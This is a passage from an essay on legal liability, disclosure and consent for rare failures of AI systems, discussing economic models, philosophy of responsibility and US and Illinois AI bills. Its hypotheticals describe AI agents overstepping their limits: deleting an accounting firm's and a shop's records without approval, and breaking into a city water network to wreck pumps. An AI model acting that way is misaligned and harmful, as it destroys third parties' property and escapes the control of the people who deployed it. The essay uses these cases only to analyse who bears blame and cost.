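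Developer liability has its own weak point, since it works only if victims can make the developer pay. The accounting firm might never find out whose agent deleted its records. If victims recovered their losses after fewer than half of the failures, liability alone would not make the safeguard worth 50 cents to the developer. (Punitive damages can partly make up for the cases that escape.)

### Developers that could not pay

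The last row of the table illustrates what economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company cannot lose more than it has, so a developer with $5 million treats a $20 million loss as a $5 million one. Its expected liability is 50 cents per use, and halving the risk saves it only 25 cents. Informed users might pay another 7 or 8 cents for the lower risk, because they know the developer could not fully compensate them, but the total would still be too low.

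*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for may take too little care and may take on activities they should avoid altogether. One of its examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Such companies also have little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay.

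The problem is less severe under negligence, because a developer that takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it still pays for the accidents that remain. Suppose the developer has $6 million to lose. Under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce its expected payments from 60 cents per use to 30 cents, so the developer wouldn't spend 50 cents on it. Under negligence, the safeguard would eliminate the whole 60 cents, so the developer would add it. American design claims work much like negligence, so they give small developers this stronger incentive, as long as a court would recognise that the safeguard was reasonable.

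How many AI developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers might cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay but that many start-ups probably could not. Some of those start-ups have since grown enormously. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, whereas Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had taken in $17 billion in the third quarter alone. But not all revenue is available to pay victims, and Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending.

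The largest developers could pay for the $20 million failure in the example, but many of the small companies that build products on other companies' models, or modify models whose weights are public, could not. A large company could also try to limit its losses by putting a risky product in a small subsidiary, although courts sometimes hold the parent company liable.

Trout doubts that inability to pay claims is the main reason leading developers might be careless, because they also stand to lose future profits. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and competitors benefiting from safety research they did not pay for. If that is right, even a developer rich enough to pay every claim might do too little. Publishing more about the risks would not remove any of these causes.

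### How disclosure affects the people who disclose

The price model assumes that disclosure changes only what buyers know, but disclosure may also change how the people disclosing behave. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with advisers who had a conflict of interest. The full results are in Cain's dissertation, which has the same title.

The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of them, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate. The rest earned more if the guess was too high, and some of their estimators received a note disclosing this.

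The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested an average of $16.48, while those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $20.16 and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Advisers also gave private estimates and earned more if these were accurate. Their advice exceeded these estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

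The estimators trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the increase in it. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, while the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses grew by less than $2.50. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69, and their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

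Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The same researchers later examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

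Students in the coin experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their estimates more accurate. A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoided this problem by asking 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses, using detailed information about each. Estimators kept the same adviser throughout, so an adviser could gain or lose their trust. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who earned more for high estimates suggested $236,137 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

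Other experiments have had more encouraging results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe studies in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect, because the people they advised could punish them, or because professional norms required them to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these studies made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in the dispute, but the objection is good and applies to rare AI failures, because a customer can't easily tell from a single disaster whether the developer was careless or unlucky.

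Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews research on laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several types of drug. A federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

None of this research involved AI developers, and warning about a dangerous product is different from an adviser disclosing a conflict of interest. Many people also take part in a company's decision to release a model, including some whose job is to object. Still, moral licensing could plausibly affect a team deciding whether to delay a release. After writing in the system card that the agent "may take destructive actions", the team might feel that customers had accepted the danger. In the studies that Cain and Banker criticise, disclosure worked better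 when somebody could punish bad conduct, which suggests that giving victims this power through liability would help.

### Liability for known dangers and the incentive not to look

Liability can also discourage developers from learning about dangers. Suppose courts held the developer in the example liable only for dangers it knew about. It would owe nothing if it never discovered the failure, but once it did, it would have to spend 50 cents per use on the safeguard or face claims averaging $2 per use. The developer would therefore be better off not running a test that would reveal the failure, even if the test were free.

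The incentive reverses if liability does not depend on knowledge. The developer then pays an average of $2 per use whether or not it looks for the failure. Finding the failure and adding the safeguard would save it a net 50 cents per use, or $5 million over ten million uses, so the search would be worth spending up to that much on.

American courts have several ways to reduce the incentive to skip tests that might reveal dangers. The main one is the rule, applied in *Borel*, that makers are liable for dangers they should have known about, so a company can't escape liability by skipping tests that a reasonable company would run. Liability for unknowable dangers, which New Jersey briefly imposed in *Beshada*, would remove the incentive more completely, but Goldberg and Zipursky think courts may have been right to pull back from such decisions. New Jersey's later rule still requires makers to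 prove that the information was unavailable, which is hard for a company that never looked for it.

Courts can also refuse to treat knowledge of a product's limits as proof of negligence, as the Georgia court did in Walters. Developers have less to fear from investigating a danger if courts will judge them on how they responded to it and won't penalize them for finding it.

These answers work least well for the rarest failures. If a failure happens once in ten million uses, a developer that ran a million realistic tests would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A court might well decide that a million tests were enough. The developer would then have little legal reason to run more, and some reason not to.

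Developers can look for rare failures much more easily after release, because they may already have records of millions of real uses. Anthropic searched its transcripts and published the serious incidents it found, so fear of liability does not always stop a company from investigating. A less conscientious developer might leave its records unread or delete them early. A court could reasonably find that such a developer should have known what the records contained, but if they have been deleted, a victim may be unable to prove what was in them.

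## Does a person who was warned lose the right to complain?

Courts let a defendant argue that an injured person knew of the danger and accepted it. A similar moral idea is that people who hear a warning and go ahead anyway have only themselves to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true and why. The answer affects how good a warning about AI must be and who can still complain despite it.

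### Scanlon's hazardous waste case

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon introduced the best-known example in his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, and returned to it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In it, a town's officials must move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes, or it will seep into the water supply. Digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of sensitive people nearby. The officials fence off the sites, wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks and warn residents to stay indoors.

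Two residents are hurt anyway. A man misses the mailings, broadcasts and loudspeaker trucks, and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings but is curious about the work, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to watch.

Scanlon stipulates that the officials did everything anyone could reasonably expect, so neither resident has a complaint against them, though the reasons seem to differ. The officials could not have made the man much safer without enormous expense, whereas the woman seems to have given up her complaint by choosing to go. Scanlon calls this second idea the Forfeiture View.

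Scanlon rejects it in favour of what he calls the Value of Choice theory. On this theory, what matters is whether the officials gave the woman a good enough opportunity to avoid harm and did enough to protect her. Her decision to climb the fence has no special force of its own. Scanlon supports this with the example of a third resident, who hears the warning, forgets it and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decided to take a risk, but Scanlon thinks he is just as responsible for his injury as the woman is for hers.

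Scanlon also suggests that a person's choice can look more important than it is because it comes last, when the other safeguards are in place and easy to overlook. A developer that warned its users but left out an affordable safeguard would be like officials who put up signs but left the trucks uncovered.

### Objections to Scanlon and to the Forfeiture View

In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon cannot explain why the curious woman has no complaint. The only value of having a choice in this example is that it makes injury less likely, but the warning made the woman's injury more likely by arousing her curiosity. Scanlon answers in the book that we should judge a warning by its value to people in general, and that this one is "generally sufficient to lead people to avoid coming to harm". Voorhoeve replies that officials often know how a population will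 react to a warning, including that it will tempt a few people, and that they should take this into account.

Even Scanlon's standard would be hard for many AI disclosures to meet, because few customers read licence terms and the usual chatbot notice seems to have little effect. If a notice seldom changes what people do, it gives them a poor opportunity to avoid harm.

Voorhoeve rejects the Forfeiture View too, and compares two policies. Under the first, officials give every resident a standard warning, but one curious person visits the site and develops a severe, incurable lung disease. Under the second, the officials cover the excavation so that exposure causes only a week's cough. This costs so much that they cannot warn everyone, and one uninformed walker gets the cough. The Forfeiture View implies that the first policy is better, because only the walker could complain. That seems clearly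 wrong, since the first policy leaves one person with an incurable disease to spare another a week's cough.

Voorhoeve proposes instead that we judge the situation of informed, capable people by what they could achieve and how likely they are to choose well, and the situation of people who had no real chance to avoid a harm by what happens to them. If both faced equally severe harm, he would protect the uninformed walker before the curious person, who at least had an opportunity to stay safe. But that priority has limits, and people also have a claim to protection from their own predictable mistakes. By this reasoning, a developer should sometimes spend money on limiting what an agent can destroy, even if that leaves less for warnings.

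In *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, Stemplowska doubts that the curious woman had a good enough opportunity. She assumes that earlier causes make everything we do inevitable, and points out that we can often predict who will ignore a warning. Telling a two-year-old that a biscuit is poisoned does not protect her from it. Adults can predictably ignore warnings too. When Australian authorities warned of a tsunami in February 2010, hundreds of people stood on Sydney's beaches waiting for it, and some swam towards it.

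Stemplowska would still hold people responsible when they risk harm without caring how it affects others. One of her examples is a driver who texts at the wheel in a country where the public pays for medical care. A customer who switches off an agent's safeguards, knowing that strangers may suffer, shows a similar disregard. This is a reason to blame the customer, but the strangers still have their own complaints.

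She also notes that someone with no complaint about an injury may still have a claim to help. The woman who climbed the fence may have nobody else to blame for her illness but still be entitled to treatment. So people may still owe help to someone who ignored a perfectly fair warning.

### What consent to a risk requires

Having a fair chance to avoid a risk is different from consenting to it. Westra, writing about environmental hazards, says that consent requires freedom to choose and a full understanding of what the choice might involve. This means the person must have the relevant information, understand it and have a real alternative. The person must also have authority over whatever is at risk. I can accept a danger to my own files, for example, but not to my neighbour's.

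Suppose a freelance designer is deciding whether to use an AI agent on her own computer. The developer may not know how often the agent fails, but she can still accept the risk if the developer tells her how uncertain it is. If consent required complete knowledge, nobody could consent to take an experimental drug. She must also understand that the agent could permanently delete her work, and clicking "accept" on unread terms does not show that she does. If she understands this and has another reasonable way to do the job, she can consent to the risk to her own files, but not on behalf of clients whose files she stores.

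Suppose an employer makes a warehouse worker work beside an AI-controlled machine. The risk is to her own body, and her training may explain the danger perfectly, but she has no real alternative if refusing would cost her the job. Westra makes a similar point about communities that depend on one industry. Scanlon describes a better arrangement, in which a society without large economic inequalities offers a bonus to people willing to work overtime. Their choices help justify the result because they choose under good conditions. The employer could move closer to this arrangement by not penalizing staff who refuse to work beside the machine.

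The accounting firm whose records the agent destroys meets only the last condition, authority over its own records. Even if the developer sent the firm a detailed letter, the firm could not avoid agents that other people run. The developer's customer may have accepted the risk, but it had no authority to accept it for the firm.

The firm could have kept backups, which are cheap and also protect against fire and theft. If it ignored repeated advice to keep them, it may bear some responsibility for the size of its loss, but failing to prepare for an intrusion does not mean it agreed to one.

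### Risks to the public at large

A developer could never get consent from everyone whom a widely used AI system might harm. If consent were always necessary, a single refusal could stop the system, and the same rule would also rule out driving. The officials in Scanlon's example don't ask the residents' permission. On his theory, they must be able to justify their actions to each person affected, on grounds that the person could not reasonably reject. They can cite the need to protect the water supply and all the precautions they took, including the warning. The warning cannot replace the rest of that justification.

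Benefits can support this justification if they reach the people at risk. Stemplowska discusses a case, adapted from examples by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a vaccine protects 95% of people and nobody can know in advance whom it will fail. On Scanlon's view, officials can truthfully tell everyone, including those who later fall ill, that the vaccine reduced their risk. They could not say this if they had known from the start which 5% it would fail.

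In another of Stemplowska's examples, a vaccine always prevents the disease but causes suicidal thoughts that kill 5% of the people who take it. Rare AI failures are more like this case, because the product itself does the harm. She thinks the victims have a complaint even if nobody could have identified them beforehand. This seems too strict if the disease would have killed far more than 5%, because the vaccine then improved everyone's chances. But she is right that unpredictability alone is not a justification, so a developer cannot answer the accounting firm by saying that the victim might have been anyone.

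Suppose an AI service exposes each of 100 million people to a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing $100,000. The average loss is 10 cents per person per year. If the service also saves everyone $5 a year, most people could reasonably accept this. But if all the savings go to the service's customers, everyone else bears the risk and gets nothing in return, and the total benefit to society is a weak justification for exposing them to it.

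Even widely shared benefits justify only the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. If a safeguard costing 2 cents per person would halve the risk, it would prevent an average of 5 cents of harm per person, so the $5 benefit would not excuse leaving it out. In the waste example, clean water justifies moving the waste, but not moving it in open trucks. People can also share in a benefit without agreeing to the risk. Glynn Davis stood to gain from the polio vaccine that he said paralysed him, and the court still thought he should have had a choice.

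In this example, about 100 people a year would lose $100,000 each. Compensating all of them would cost $10 million, or 10 cents for each person who gained $5. The arrangement would be hard to justify to the victims if the people who benefited refused to pay that. Compensation does much less to justify the arrangement when the failure kills somebody.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments on blame show how jurors and the public might react to a warning, but not whether the reaction is justified. In *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation*, Laughery and colleagues (1998) asked students to read about accidents with consumer products and divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the retailer and the consumer. The students usually assigned little responsibility to the retailer.

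| Experiment | Warning | Consumer's share | Manufacturer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (29 students) | Present | 94% | 4% |
| | Absent | 68% | 31% |
| 2 (71 students) | Good | 79% | 15% |
| | Poor | 76% | 20% |
| | Absent | 41% | 50% |
| 3 (38 students, who saw both warnings) | Good | 83% | 11% |
| | Poor | 69% | 25% |
| 4 (88 students) | Present | 85% | 11% |
| | Absent | 41% | 49% |

In one story, a woman takes ibuprofen late in pregnancy and her baby, who has no choice in the matter, suffers brain damage. Students gave the mother 51% of the responsibility when the story mentioned no warning and 91% when there was one on the label, although the story did not mention her reading it.

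In the second experiment, a vague warning without colour or pictures shifted almost as much responsibility as a clear one. The quality of the warning made a difference only in the third experiment, where students could compare the two. People may therefore give a manufacturer credit for warning them without asking whether the warning was useful, which is the question that matters most on Scanlon's view. The severity of the injury had little effect overall, but for nearly every product, when there was a warning, students held manufacturers somewhat more responsible for severe injuries than for minor ones.

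These were small groups of students, and the warnings they saw generally told people how to avoid the danger. A disclaimer that a product sometimes fails may work differently. In an experiment from the UK government's *Smart Products* (2023), 141 people baked virtual bread while they could also play a memory game. About half had a smart oven with a sensor that was supposed to switch it off before the bread burned. The instructions said the sensor "does not work 100% of the time", and it worked 66% of the time. These people still blamed the manufacturer for burned loaves more than users of an ordinary oven did. Everyone with the smart oven saw the disclaimer, so we can't tell whether it reduced the blame. The stakes were also low, since a burned loaf cost them only pennies.

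Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, felt that companies were using disclaimers to deflect blame.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in imaginary AI cases. In one, a man with a kidney condition ignored an AI's advice to see a doctor before starting a diet. He also fasted, on a friend's suggestion, and the fasting damaged his kidneys. Participants gave him 64.3% of the fault on average, but the AI's diet had done no harm, so the case is weak evidence about warnings of an AI's own failures.

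Another case is closer to the accounting firm's. A shop owner shared a server with a restaurant, whose owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website. The agent deleted the shop's records without asking for approval. The shop owner had ignored two emails from the server company recommending backups, and people who judged the case assigned him 41.2% of the fault on average. But he had also set up the shared server and promised to manage it, which the accounting firm never did. All the judges read about the ignored emails, so the result doesn't show how much of the blame came from ignoring them.

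Nguyen and colleagues also let participants blame the AI itself, and 36% did so in at least one case. They then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. Some of this was everyone's share growing in proportion, but in 26 of 95 answers the user's or victim's share grew by more than that. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and lowered the company's from 40% to 30%. The participant had learned nothing new about what the victim had done, so the change in the rules was no reason to blame the victim more.

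## Should publishing safety information earn immunity from lawsuits?

A developer that publishes a risk today cannot be sure whether the disclosure will help its defence in court, make no difference, or become evidence for the plaintiff. Two American bills, neither of which has become law, would make a developer immune from certain lawsuits if it published specified safety information. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* covers errors by AI that professionals use in their work for clients, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) covers disasters.

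### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Its findings state that uncertainty about liability slows responsible adoption of AI in professional work, and that professionals often know too little about AI tools to judge when to use them. The bill would have developers publish more about their AI tools, while professionals, who already have a duty to understand the tools they use, would bear more of the responsibility for mistakes.

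The immunity applies when a "learned professional" uses an AI product while serving a client. A learned professional is an individual with specialised training and a government licence or certificate, who owes clients a duty of care and uses independent judgment when working with tools. Doctors and lawyers would normally qualify, but the immunity would not apply when a man asks a chatbot about his own chest pain. A patient might argue that a doctor who approved the AI's suggestions without reading them was not using independent judgment, so the developer had no immunity.

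To qualify, a developer must provide three things:

- A public model card, covering training data sources, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers.
- A public model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include hidden system prompts, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to human raters. The developer may remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing.
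- Clear and conspicuous documentation for professionals, describing the product's known limitations, its failure modes and the work it is suited to.

The comparison with peers is a weak test, since current system cards contain little information about how often severe failures happen. The word "known" also means a developer does not have to describe failures it has never found.

Suppose an AI system helps doctors choose doses. It misreads a kidney test once in 200,000 prescriptions and recommends a dangerous dose. Each error causes about $1 million of harm, or an average of $5 per prescription. The developer describes the error in all the required documents but does not add an automatic check that would catch it for $2 per prescription. A doctor misses the mistake, and a patient is badly injured.

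Under ordinary law, the patient could bring a design claim, because the check costs less than the harm it would prevent. The RISE Act would normally block that claim by making the developer immune from all civil liability for the error. This immunity goes further than the learned intermediary rule, which still allows design claims. Drug makers also get a lenient design test, but the FDA examines their drugs, whereas no regulator would have to examine the AI system or its model card.

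The patient could still sue the developer for recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill does not define recklessness, and courts define it in different ways. Under one volume of the Third Restatement, a person is reckless if they know of a risk and omit a precaution whose burden is so small compared with the risk that omitting it shows indifference. By publishing the error, the developer would have proved that it knew of the risk, so the dispute would be over whether omitting the check showed indifference. Leaving out a $2 check that prevents $5 of harm is probably unreasonable without being reckless, but the patient would have a much better case if the check cost two cents.

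The patient could also sue the doctor for malpractice, and perhaps the hospital. If both had been reasonably careful, nobody would have to pay. The immunity also covers claims by people other than patients, so a doctor who lost probably could not recover the money from the developer. Strangers could not sue the developer either. If a lawyer's AI agent deleted the accounting firm's records while working on a client's case, the firm would have no claim against the developer, even though it had never hired the lawyer.

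A developer must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only for later harm that the delay caused. So if it discovered the dosing error on 1 March and a patient was injured on 20 March, the developer would probably still be immune, even though it could have emailed every customer the day it found the error.

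The bill would still allow state-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, and conduct outside professional use. A patient could therefore sue a developer that deliberately hid the dosing error.

The immunity would usefully remove one reason for developers to avoid looking for dangers, because a developer could publish what it found and remain immune. But the developer would also have less reason to fix those dangers, unless hospitals demanded a safer product or failing to fix them was bad enough to count as reckless.

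The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The bill had not become law by its planned start date of 1 December 2025, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill would protect companies that have trained a frontier model, defined as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations or cost over $100 million in computing.

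The immunity covers "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also happen in one of two ways. Either the model causes or materially enables it through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

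A developer would be immune if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents on its website. One is a safety and security protocol, with a summary of how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would concern it, and how it limits the risks. The other is a transparency report on the particular model, with a summary of the test results and the steps taken in response.

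These conditions are easy to meet. SB 3444 does not require the test results to be good, or an outsider to check them. The developer must have followed its protocol before releasing the model, but the bill does not mention following it afterwards. The developer may remove trade secrets and other proprietary information without giving reasons for each removal. It can skip both documents if it reasonably expects no material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated.

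A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for advanced models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. These routes are better because they involve someone outside the company, but they are optional.

Suppose a delivery company leaves an AI agent running overnight to repair its scheduling software. The agent breaks into an Illinois city's water network and wrecks the pumps, causing $1.2 billion of damage. The developer had published both documents, including a warning that its agents sometimes attack outside systems, so the city could not sue the developer without proving intent or recklessness. It could sue the delivery company, because the immunity covers only developers, but it would have to prove the company was careless, and few delivery companies could pay $1.2 billion.

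If the damage had been $900 million, SB 3444 would not apply and the developer could owe the whole amount. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $1.2 billion to $900 million could therefore cost the developer up to $900 million. A liability rule should not reward a company for making a disaster bigger, even if no sensible company would plan to do so.

The table shows whom each victim could sue, though not whether the victim would win.

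| Victim | Existing law | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient injured by the disclosed dosing error | Doctor, hospital and developer | Doctor and hospital; the developer only under an exception such as recklessness | Same as existing law |
| City with $1.2 billion of damage | Delivery company and developer | Same as existing law | Delivery company; the developer only for intent or recklessness |
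| City with $900 million of damage | Delivery company and developer | Same as existing law | Same as existing law |
| Accounting firm that loses its records | The agent's user and developer | Same as existing law, unless a licensed professional was using the agent for a client | Same as existing law |

### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's case for SB 3444 was mostly that state laws should be consistent. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" could cause friction without making anyone much safer, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Jamie Radice, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry group,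 told the hearing that differing state laws are hard for smaller companies to follow. These are fair reasons for states to agree on what developers must publish, but they don't justify giving developers immunity for publishing it.

A better argument for immunity is that developers may publish less if plaintiffs can quote their reports in court, as California has quoted OpenAI's warnings. Legislators could address this with a rule narrower than immunity. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove the maker was at fault, because makers might otherwise hesitate to improve their products. A similar rule could protect candid risk reports, and victims could still prove their case with other evidence.

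Critics thought the bill asked for too little. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it does something highly dangerous, and that proving a developer intended a harm involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a weak requirement. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the question left out the bill's conditions, so the poll measures opposition to immunity in general more than opposition to this bill.

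Anthropic also opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, since SB 3444 would not affect liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. But the immunity would have protected Anthropic too, which gives its opposition some weight.

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents. It would also have barred them from using or releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", even if they disclosed the risk. The state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

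As introduced, SB 3261 would have required large chatbot companies to plan for harms such as a model injuring a child or causing severe emotional distress, and to report deaths and injuries, with state penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. The bill included no new right for families to sue and no immunity for companies. Munis reports that it would have made developers liable for these harms, which overstates the introduced version.

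### What Illinois enacted

By April, Cunningham was backing away from the immunity in SB 3444. PPC Land reports that he told Politico it was "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping liability relief. The legislature's record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. It lists no vote. SB 3261 also seems to have stalled. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists no votes either, and the last action it shows is an extension of the bill's deadline to 22 May.

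The Illinois legislature instead passed a third bill, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate approved it on 21 May, the day before sending SB 3444 back, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Five senators voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously.

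SB 315 concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. From 2028, frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. The law also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

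California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier AI law all require developers to publish frameworks and reports, but none offers immunity from private lawsuits in return. The three laws use the same basic model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and define catastrophic risk in virtually the same way. Only the Illinois law requires independent audits. The California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers, but New York's does not.

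MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this common approach as the basis for a national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". This weakens the case for SB 3444, because states can get developers to publish safety information by requiring it, and OpenAI, the company behind the immunity bill, supported a law that did so without immunity.

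Still, the accounting firm and the developer's customer would have learned little from the disclosures these laws require. An agent that destroys one company's records does harm far below the catastrophic threshold. A developer could obey the Illinois law in full without publishing how often such failures happen.

### Compliance and false statements in private lawsuits

A developer that obeys Illinois's SB 315 can still lose a lawsuit, because the duties it imposes do not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The city with the wrecked pumps could sue the developer for negligence or a defective design, even if every required document was accurate and on time.

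Compliance may still help the defence. Under section 4 of the Third Restatement, a court may consider whether a product met the relevant safety laws, but meeting them does not prove that its design was sound. Compliance with a law that mainly requires disclosure deserves even less weight on this question, because a developer can comply by describing its precautions, whether or not they are good enough.

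SB 315 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made reasonably and in good faith does not break the rule. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only the attorney general can sue for them, and the money goes to a state fund.

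The law gives victims no right to sue over a false statement. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, amendments clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Those who had asked for changes to the bill included Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans.

A false statement could still matter in a lawsuit brought on other grounds. A customer who chose an agent because its developer falsely claimed to isolate it from outside systems might sue for misrepresentation. The accounting firm could not easily do so, because it never read the claim or relied on it. But it could cite the claim in a negligence case to show that the developer knew isolation was important and did not provide it. Courts also often treat violating a safety law as evidence of negligence. The developer would reply that SB 315 creates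 no civil liability and concerns much larger disasters than the loss of one firm's records.

The audits may be more useful to victims than the ban on false statements. Each auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days. If an auditor reported that a developer had skipped its own pre-release checks, the city's lawyers could start with that finding. Incident reports will be harder to get because Illinois has exempted them from public records requests, though a court might still order a developer to hand over its own copies.

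### Federal proposals

Congress could change these rules by overriding state law, but the effect on lawsuits would depend heavily on the wording. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices that differ from federal ones also blocked many injury lawsuits. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), a federal statute blocked state boat safety standards but preserved liability under state law, and the Court let an injury lawsuit proceed. A federal AI law might therefore replace the Illinois framework rules but leave the city's negligence claim intact, or it might block both.

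In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed its effect on state law, as Capitol Releases reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the federal government and participating states could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Like the penalties in Illinois, these would punish a developer without compensating its victims.

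In September, Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill but had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The city would want to know whether victims could sue for a breach of the new design duty, or only the government could enforce it.

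Two October proposals would expand liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for the agents' hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). This could help the city, and perhaps the accounting firm if the agent had broken into its system. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan evidently considers this compatible with limiting what states can require of developers.

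The politics have since shifted further from immunity. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing AI bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse in January and have to be reintroduced. Any new liability law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

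## What would other liability rules do with a disclosed risk?

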